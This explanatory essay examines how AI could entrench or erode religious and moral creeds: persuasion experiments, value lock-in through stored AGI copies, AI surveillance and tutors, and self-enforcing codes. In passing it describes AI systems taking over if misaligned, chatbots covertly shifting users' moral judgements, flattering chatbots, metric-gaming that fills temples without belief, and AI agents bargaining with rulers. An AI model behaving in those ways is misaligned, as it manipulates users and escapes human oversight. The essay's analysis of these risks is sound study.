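AI makes it very easy to write a new doctrine, its scriptures and its answers to critics. It can also make a small group persuasive. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a small, freely available model to choose its most persuasive replies. This raised the model's persuasive effect from about 6 to 9 points, at least matching that of a much larger commercial model. They warn that people promoting radical religious ideologies could do the same.

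A doctrine still needs followers, and AI can't supply the first hundred people who turn up every week. Suppliers of doctrine may therefore multiply much faster than working communities. So far, religious competition has changed which creed people follow without making more of them devout, and competition among the communities that do form would probably have the same effect.

The opposite danger is that one supplier controls which arguments people hear. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) point out that even if everyone had equal access to the best models, the companies that build them could decide which positions the models will argue for. A state could go further and allow only one model, which would teach the official creed.

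One of the two reasons market theorists had to expect such a monopoly to decay was that no single church can suit everyone. An AI-run monopoly could partly avoid this problem by giving strict answers to people who want strictness and gentle ones to people who don't. But a monopoly meant to include everyone can't use strictness to drive out half-hearted members. Tailoring would also create pluralism within the creed if neighbours compared their answers and found that the same authority had told one of them that a practice was a grave wrong and the other that it was harmless.

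The other reason was that clergy with secure salaries stop trying. An AI system would keep working without a salary, so this kind of laziness might disappear. But the people in charge of it could still become lazy, because with no rival to lose members to, they would have little reason to pay for improvements or find out whether anyone was convinced. They might measure success by how often people used the system or professed agreement, and the system could become good at increasing both without convincing anyone. Late Soviet officials had a similar problem, since people attended meetings and repeated slogans without necessarily believing in them.

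It is also doubtful that monopolies decay for these reasons, since privileged churches in Swiss cantons showed no such decay. If the main threats to a creed are changes in upbringing and how people live, an AI-run monopoly might avoid laziness and still lose its followers.

### A moral code without outsiders

Suppose every adult in a society of 10 million professes the same moral code, and no foreigners or minorities reject it. Berger's "all those others" don't exist, so outsiders can't expose people to other value systems.

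Rival views would still appear, as they did when a professor of theology started the Reformation from inside the Catholic Church. The code's rules would conflict in hard cases, and people would disagree about which should give way. Old books would describe societies that lived differently. New technology would raise questions the code's founders never considered, and people who did badly under the code would have a reason to look for its flaws.

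Without AI, most of these doubts would not spread. Suppose 10,000 people, or one adult in 1,000, seriously doubt the code and are scattered at random. A doubter who knows 150 people has only about a 14% chance of knowing another doubter, and would have to voice their own doubts to find out. In the group-size model, such a small minority would almost certainly shrink if large groups have a strong extra attraction.

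An AI system that explained any view on request would change this. Every doubter could get a clear statement of the objection, the best arguments for it and a list of earlier thinkers who had shared it. The system could also help them work out the attractive alternative that Taylor thought doubters needed. All 10,000 could do this at once, without risking a conversation with a neighbour.

A system that screened rival views would do the reverse. It could answer each objection at length before the doubter mentioned it to anyone else. A single conversation would probably have little lasting effect, but the system could return to the subject whenever the doubt came back. This could happen without anyone ordering it. If everyone who wrote the training text and everyone who rated the answers held the code, the model would tend to learn that objections to it are mistakes.

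The number of independent developers would partly determine which kind of system the society got. Models from different companies already give conflicting advice about religion, apparently without anyone intending it. With two or three developers, a citizen could notice that the models disagreed about a hard case and conclude that the code did not settle it. With only one developer, citizens would not see such disagreement unless they could run their own models.

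If developers gave people what they liked, the result would be less predictable. An agreeable chatbot would tell contented citizens that the code was right and each of the 10,000 doubters that their objections were sound, making both groups more certain of their views. But the doubters might all have different objections, and they could form a rival movement only if they found one another and agreed on what should replace the code.

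## How AI could change upbringing and enforcement

The creeds that eroded shared two weaknesses. Their adherents died, so someone had to persuade each new generation, and the officials who enforced the creeds could stop believing. AI tutors, longer lives and better surveillance might reduce the first weakness. AI officials could remove the second, because they would not age or retire and so would have no successors to win over.

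Some philosophers fear this would lead to value lock-in, where one set of values stays dominant for a very long time and nobody can in practice displace it.

### Four premises about lasting institutions

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, contains the most detailed argument that lock-in is possible. It assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. The argument has four premises:

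1. An institution can store its values exactly, however complicated they are.
2. It can build AGI systems that interpret those values in new situations and act on them.
3. It can use copies, resets and error correction to stop the values from drifting.
4. If it has no military or economic rival, it can prevent rebels and outsiders from disrupting it.

Finnveden and colleagues conclude that such an institution could last for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They argue only that this is feasible, and say little about how likely it is.

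Writing is a poor way to preserve values. Nobody can ask the Bible's writers, for example, about technologies they never imagined. An AGI system could spend years learning what an institution's founders meant, including how they would decide unusual cases, and the institution could then store the whole system. This could preserve almost any values, and one of the paper's examples is that people should revere a particular religion.

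Developers do not yet know how to make advanced AI reliably pursue the goals they intend. Finnveden and colleagues think developers could solve an easier version of this problem with enough time. It is easier because lock-in needs only human-level AI, and an institution without rivals could use slow, expensive methods because it could ban faster systems. If developers fail, Finnveden and colleagues expect AI systems with unintended goals to take over, so human life would not continue as before.

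Even a well-made system might change as it learns. To limit this, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original system for each important decision. It could brief several copies differently, let them debate, and take a majority vote. Copies with little experience could also supervise those with more.

The last premise depends on the number of loyal AI systems. They could greatly outnumber people, do all the essential work, and watch anyone who might build dangerous weapons or a rival power. The institution could also survive any local disaster by keeping copies of everything it needed around the world.

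### What a million years requires

To have a 90% chance of lasting a million years, an institution must keep its chance of failing each year to about one in ten million. Stored data is surprisingly easy to protect that well. In a hypothetical archive, each copy has an independent 1% chance of damage each year, and every December staff restore the damaged copies to match the majority.

| Copies | Chance in one year that most are damaged | Chance of this within a million years |
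|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | Virtually certain |
| 3 | 0.03% | Virtually certain |
| 9 | 1 in 82 million | 1.2% |
| 15 | 1 in 1.7 trillion | Less than 1 in a million |

Natural disasters are not much of an obstacle either. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate that such disasters have about a one in 10,000 chance of ending human civilization this century. At that rate, human civilization would have a 37% chance of surviving for a million years, and AI systems would be hardier because they don't need crops or sunlight.

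The table's figures hold only if the copies fail independently, but identical minds can make the same mistake. If there were a 1 in 100,000 chance each year that the same bad argument would mislead every copy, the institution would have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of avoiding this for a million years, and adding copies would not help. Briefing the copies differently should catch some shared errors, but not those they would make however they were briefed.

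The paper's other solution is to keep the copies from encountering dangerous arguments. An institution could ban some kinds of philosophy, or halt technological and social change altogether so that its systems never faced a question the founders had not considered. Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident about a million years on Earth because a completely stagnant society could last that long. They consider the premises about storage and disruption solid, but are less sure that AGI would interpret values faithfully and never drift. The argument therefore depends heavily on dominance and stagnation, since an institution that still had rivals could not safely stagnate.

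### Keeping the rules without the believers

Human creeds have never been passed on nearly this reliably. If parents passed a creed on to 99% of their children and nobody converted to it, only 37% of people would hold it after 100 generations, or a little under 3,000 years. Actual losses have often been much larger, and they lead to national decline as older generations die and younger ones replace them.

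Enforcement also depended on people who could change their minds. In Leipzig on 9 October 1989, for example, the police did not shoot at protesters. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who argued that the replacement of one leader by another was the largest source of ideological change in communist Russia and China. He also thought Soviet party members lost faith when they saw that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A worldwide institution run by AGI would not need successors, and there would be no foreign countries to compare it with.

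However, this argument concerns only the institution's values, and its subjects could believe something else. Finnveden and colleagues think the institution would probably not need to control what ideas people spread, because unbelievers could not threaten it. An institution devoted to a religion could use guards to fill every temple each week for a million years, and surveys of religion could then record perfect attendance even if nobody believed.

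In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that later rulers could preserve belief too. He expects most new minds to be AI systems, whose makers could choose their values. A state whose citizens were designed to support it would hardly need to watch them. If these AI systems counted as members of society, cohort replacement would strengthen the creed, since each new cohort would believe it from the start.

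MacAskill thinks people may eventually be able to choose their biological children's preferences as well. Until they can, adults will still have to convince children of the creed.

### AI tutors

An AI tutor could teach a child for several hours a day, remember every doubt the child expressed and answer each one patiently. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of possible dangers, suggests that people's beliefs might come to depend almost entirely on which AI systems they use most. This is speculation, and the closest experiment involved adults.

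In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people rated moral scenarios and then discussed eight of them with a chatbot. In four of the discussions, the chatbot had instructions to make their judgements stricter or more lenient. Only those judgements shifted, by 0.7 to 1.6 standard deviations, and two weeks later the shifts had grown to between 1.0 and 2.1. In the political experiments, by contrast, most of AI's effect faded. The study was small and followed participants for only two weeks. They did not notice that the chatbot was trying to influence them, and children might be even less likely to notice.

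If tutors worked this well for years, they could greatly slow a creed's decline. In the hypothetical population where 80% of religious parents' children stayed religious, 21% of people were religious after seven generations. If tutors raised the rate from 80% to 95%, 70% of people would be religious after seven generations.

There are reasons to expect AI tutors to have less influence on children's beliefs and religious practice. Like a robot preacher, a tutor cannot make the sacrifices it praises. Some Soviet pupils became believers despite years of atheist teaching. A tutor might also persuade a child that a doctrine was correct without giving the child any reason to attend worship.

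AI tutors could have a larger effect by changing whom children meet. Separate schooling leaves many ultra-Orthodox boys poorly prepared for work. An AI tutor that worked within the tradition could teach a boy engineering without an outside teacher or secular classmates. It would also be easier for him to support himself if he left the community. Skilled kibbutz members were the most likely to leave, so better tutoring could weaken a closed community as well as protect it.

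The effect of AI tutors on upbringing would depend largely on who chose them. Minority parents who chose their own could raise their children more thoroughly in their beliefs, and a dominant creed would have trouble reaching those children. If the state chose, tutors would teach the official creed even in dissenters' homes. Parents there could still contradict the tutor, but they might hesitate if it was listening.

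### Longer lives

Longer lives would slow cohort replacement. Suppose every age group is the same size, people become adults at 18, and everyone dies at 80. People who come of age after a given year will make up half of all adults 31 years later. If medicine extends every life to 200 in that same year, nobody dies of old age for 120 years, and the newcomers need 62 years to reach half. If people also have fewer children, it takes even longer.

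This would help whatever older adults already believe, so a secular majority would benefit as much as a religious one. The effect also depends on people keeping the outlook of their youth for two centuries. Most adults' religiosity changes little over the decades that surveys have covered, but nobody knows whether that would hold through the extra careers and marriages of a much longer life.

Long-lived leaders could matter more than long-lived citizens. MacAskill imagines Stalin training an AI to closely imitate him and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. Merely keeping Stalin himself alive past 1953 might have had only a modest effect. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg finding that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing. Most dictators apparently lose power for other reasons, such as coups, which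 loyal AI soldiers might prevent but a long life alone would not.

### Surveillance

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse point out that AI could search vast amounts of data for dissenters. Past governments had too few informers to watch everyone closely. Finnveden and colleagues estimated that in 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain. At that price, using AI to watch one person around the clock would have cost about $88,000 a year. They note that the price of computation has historically fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade, so by 2032 the same surveillance might cost between $300 and $15,000 a year.

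Such a system would make dissent riskier, so more people would hide their views. It could also help a government find the few people whose protest would lead others to join. In Timur Kuran's imagined society of ten, a government that knew how many others each person needed to see protesting before joining in could arrest the one person willing to protest alone, and nobody would march. Good enough surveillance would also make revolts less likely to surprise rulers.

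The same information would be dangerous to a government if it became public. Citizens who thought they were almost alone in their disbelief might learn that most of their neighbours shared it. The government would try to keep such findings secret, as East Germany did with its youth surveys, but they could still leak, as Iran's own poll did.

Reliable lie detection would let a state punish disbelief itself rather than its outward signs. It would also let believers prove their sincerity, and a child could learn whether her parents worshipped out of faith or fear. This would help a creed if most of its adherents believed what they professed, and badly damage it if most did not.

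Fear of such a test might lead people to alter their own beliefs. MacAskill suggests that future technology could let people choose their beliefs precisely, and that a zealot might choose unshakeable certainty. Others might do the same under social pressure. Enforcement would then produce real conviction, which governments have so far achieved only slowly and mainly through the upbringing of children.

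### A moral code without a ruler

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its supremacy. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) gives a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic and a superintelligent machine as examples. A singleton could contain many people with different aims, as a democracy does.

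A singleton could also exist without a ruler. Bostrom suggests that a single moral code might spread everywhere if it required followers to favour one another. Once enough people had adopted it and could recognise one another, everyone else would have a selfish reason to join. A code detailed enough to coordinate the whole world's behaviour would then be a singleton.

A simple model shows what this requires. Suppose that obeying the code costs a person *c*, and that the favour of other followers is worth *b* if everyone follows it. A share *s* of people follow the code, and monitors expose a pretender with probability *m*. A follower gains *sb* − *c*, while a pretender gains *sb*(1 − *m*). Obeying is therefore the better choice when

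*s* × *b* × *m* > *c*

Suppose *b* is 10 and *c* is 2. If monitors catch 90% of pretenders, obeying the code is better than pretending once 22% of people obey it. If they catch 25%, that threshold rises to 80%. If they catch only 10%, pretending is always better, so the code is not self-enforcing.

This formula does not include belief, so the code could survive after people stop believing in it. With human monitors, though, *m* depends on belief, because neighbours who think the code is nonsense have little reason to report one another. In the example, a universal code would hold as belief declined until monitors caught fewer than 20% of pretenders. At that point, everyone would have a reason to stop obeying at about the same time. Outsiders would see decades of apparent loyalty followed by a sudden collapse, much as they did in eastern Europe.

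AI monitors could keep catching 90% of people who only pretend to believe, even after the last real believer had died, so people would go on obeying a code that none of them accepted. Citizens could end this at the next election if the code let them amend it by vote. Otherwise, no one would have the authority to repeal it, and there would be no rulers to overthrow.

The gap between the code and people's beliefs may or may not keep growing. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) predicts that values built into governing systems in 2026 would stay fixed while human morality changed, and that by 2050 the systems would work against what people wanted. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes a force that could keep the gap from growing. In its mathematical model, institutions influence users, users influence AI, and AI influences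 institutions, which can trap a whole population in one set of norms. Values that developers write into AI also pull subcultures towards a common centre.

The two predictions differ because the system can reshape its users only in the second. Both come from theory, so neither is evidence about what real people would do. Iran is a reason not to assume that constant official teaching closes the gap, but its officials could not talk privately with every citizen every day, as an AI system might.

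### Hanson's doubts about frozen values

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that AI would stay as constant as this argument requires. In the Overcoming Bias post *AGI Is Sacred*, he compares common ideas about AGI to the Christian idea of God as unchanging and free of internal conflict. He writes that people often assume an AGI would have a separate "values" module, which its makers could freeze without making the rest of the system less capable. He sees no good reason to believe this, since values might be spread through many complicated parts of the system.

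Hanson adds that large software systems rot. Programmers keep adapting them to a changing world until they become so hard to modify that someone replaces them. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, an Overcoming Bias post replying to MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, he notes that firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members, but their values often change greatly. The values of an AI that never dies could also change.

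*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) gives a related reason for doubt: today's language models learn a complex mixture of values, and forcing a model to maximize just one would encourage it to exploit loopholes. An AI system that had to maximize reverence, as measured by temple attendance, might fill temples in ways the religion's founders would have hated.

Finnveden and colleagues partly answer Hanson's objection. They accept that an AGI's values might be spread throughout its mind, as human values seem to be, so they propose resets and supervision. But a system reset to its original state loses whatever it has learned since. An institution would have to choose between systems that understand the present world and systems that closely resemble their founders' design. It could avoid this choice by stopping the world from changing, but only if it had no rivals. Hanson expects many specialized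 AI systems under competing organizations, so the deeper disagreement is about whether one power would dominate.

### Disputes over what the values mean

A perfectly preserved mind might still not know how to apply its values to a new situation. Suppose an institution exists to protect reverence for a religion, and a popular movement wants to worship in virtual temples. A fresh copy of the original mind would first have to learn what a virtual temple was, and its verdict might depend on who explained it.

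Finnveden and colleagues suggest warning signs that a judgement reflects drift. A well-informed copy might contradict the founders' clear instructions, for example, or copies might reach different verdicts after hearing the same arguments in a different order. If the copies disagreed and nobody could resolve the disagreement, the institution could choose an option that no copy considered catastrophic, even if none thought it best.

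A stored AGI would solve the problem of late Soviet officials, who repeated old wording because nobody had the authority to reinterpret it. MacAskill compares a stored AGI to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to explain the US Constitution. But within a few years of writing the Constitution, Madison and Hamilton disagreed bitterly about what it allowed. An institution that stored several founders would preserve their disagreements. Storing only one would avoid this, but would still preserve that person's mistakes.

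### Who would build it

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, object that no institution in history has had the uncontested military and economic dominance the argument needs. They think the important question is how such an institution could arise, which depends more on politics than on technology. Elections, separated powers and individual rights exist partly to prevent such dominance, so it is unclear why people who have these protections would agree to give them up. AI agents might also have goals of their own and bargain with rulers instead of obeying them.

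That last point would not hold if developers could make AI loyal. Forethought's *Liberalism Forever*, an interview with two authors about their paper, discusses how loyal AI bureaucrats and soldiers could make autocracy more competitive, because a ruler would no longer need a coalition of human supporters. The paper's historical argument is therefore weakest for a country that is already autocratic.

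MacAskill argues in a 2025 essay that lock-in can begin without total dominance. A government that could secure itself for ten years might use them to secure the next 20, then the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". At that rate, the government would reach a million years in 17 stages. If each stage had a 95% chance of success, it would have only a 42% chance of completing them all, so it would have to become much more secure along the way. It would also have to keep the same goals throughout.

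Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that almost nobody may want to build an institution that its own founders could never change. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, MacAskill recommended fixing a process of deliberation instead of an outcome, as the US Constitutional Convention did. His Forethought essay series *Better Futures* includes explicitly temporary commitments among the ways to keep options open. Hanson considers even a long period of reflection risky, because a central power strong enough to protect it could also impose its own values.

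MacAskill compares society to hot glass that people can still shape but that may soon set. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) calls it contentious to claim either that society is so malleable now or that societies tend to become more rigid over time. The Protestant Reformation is an obvious counterexample, since it followed a thousand years of Catholic dominance in western Europe. MacAskill replied in 2025 that the main causes of past change, such as death, foreign rivals and new technology, could all end.

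If they could, waiting to decide also has a drawback. *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026), also from Forethought, argues that some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will gain from them, just as a homeowner has to buy insurance before the fire. Two rival creeds with an even chance of becoming dominant might both promise to tolerate the loser and have AI enforce the promise. Once one had clearly won, it would have little reason to agree.
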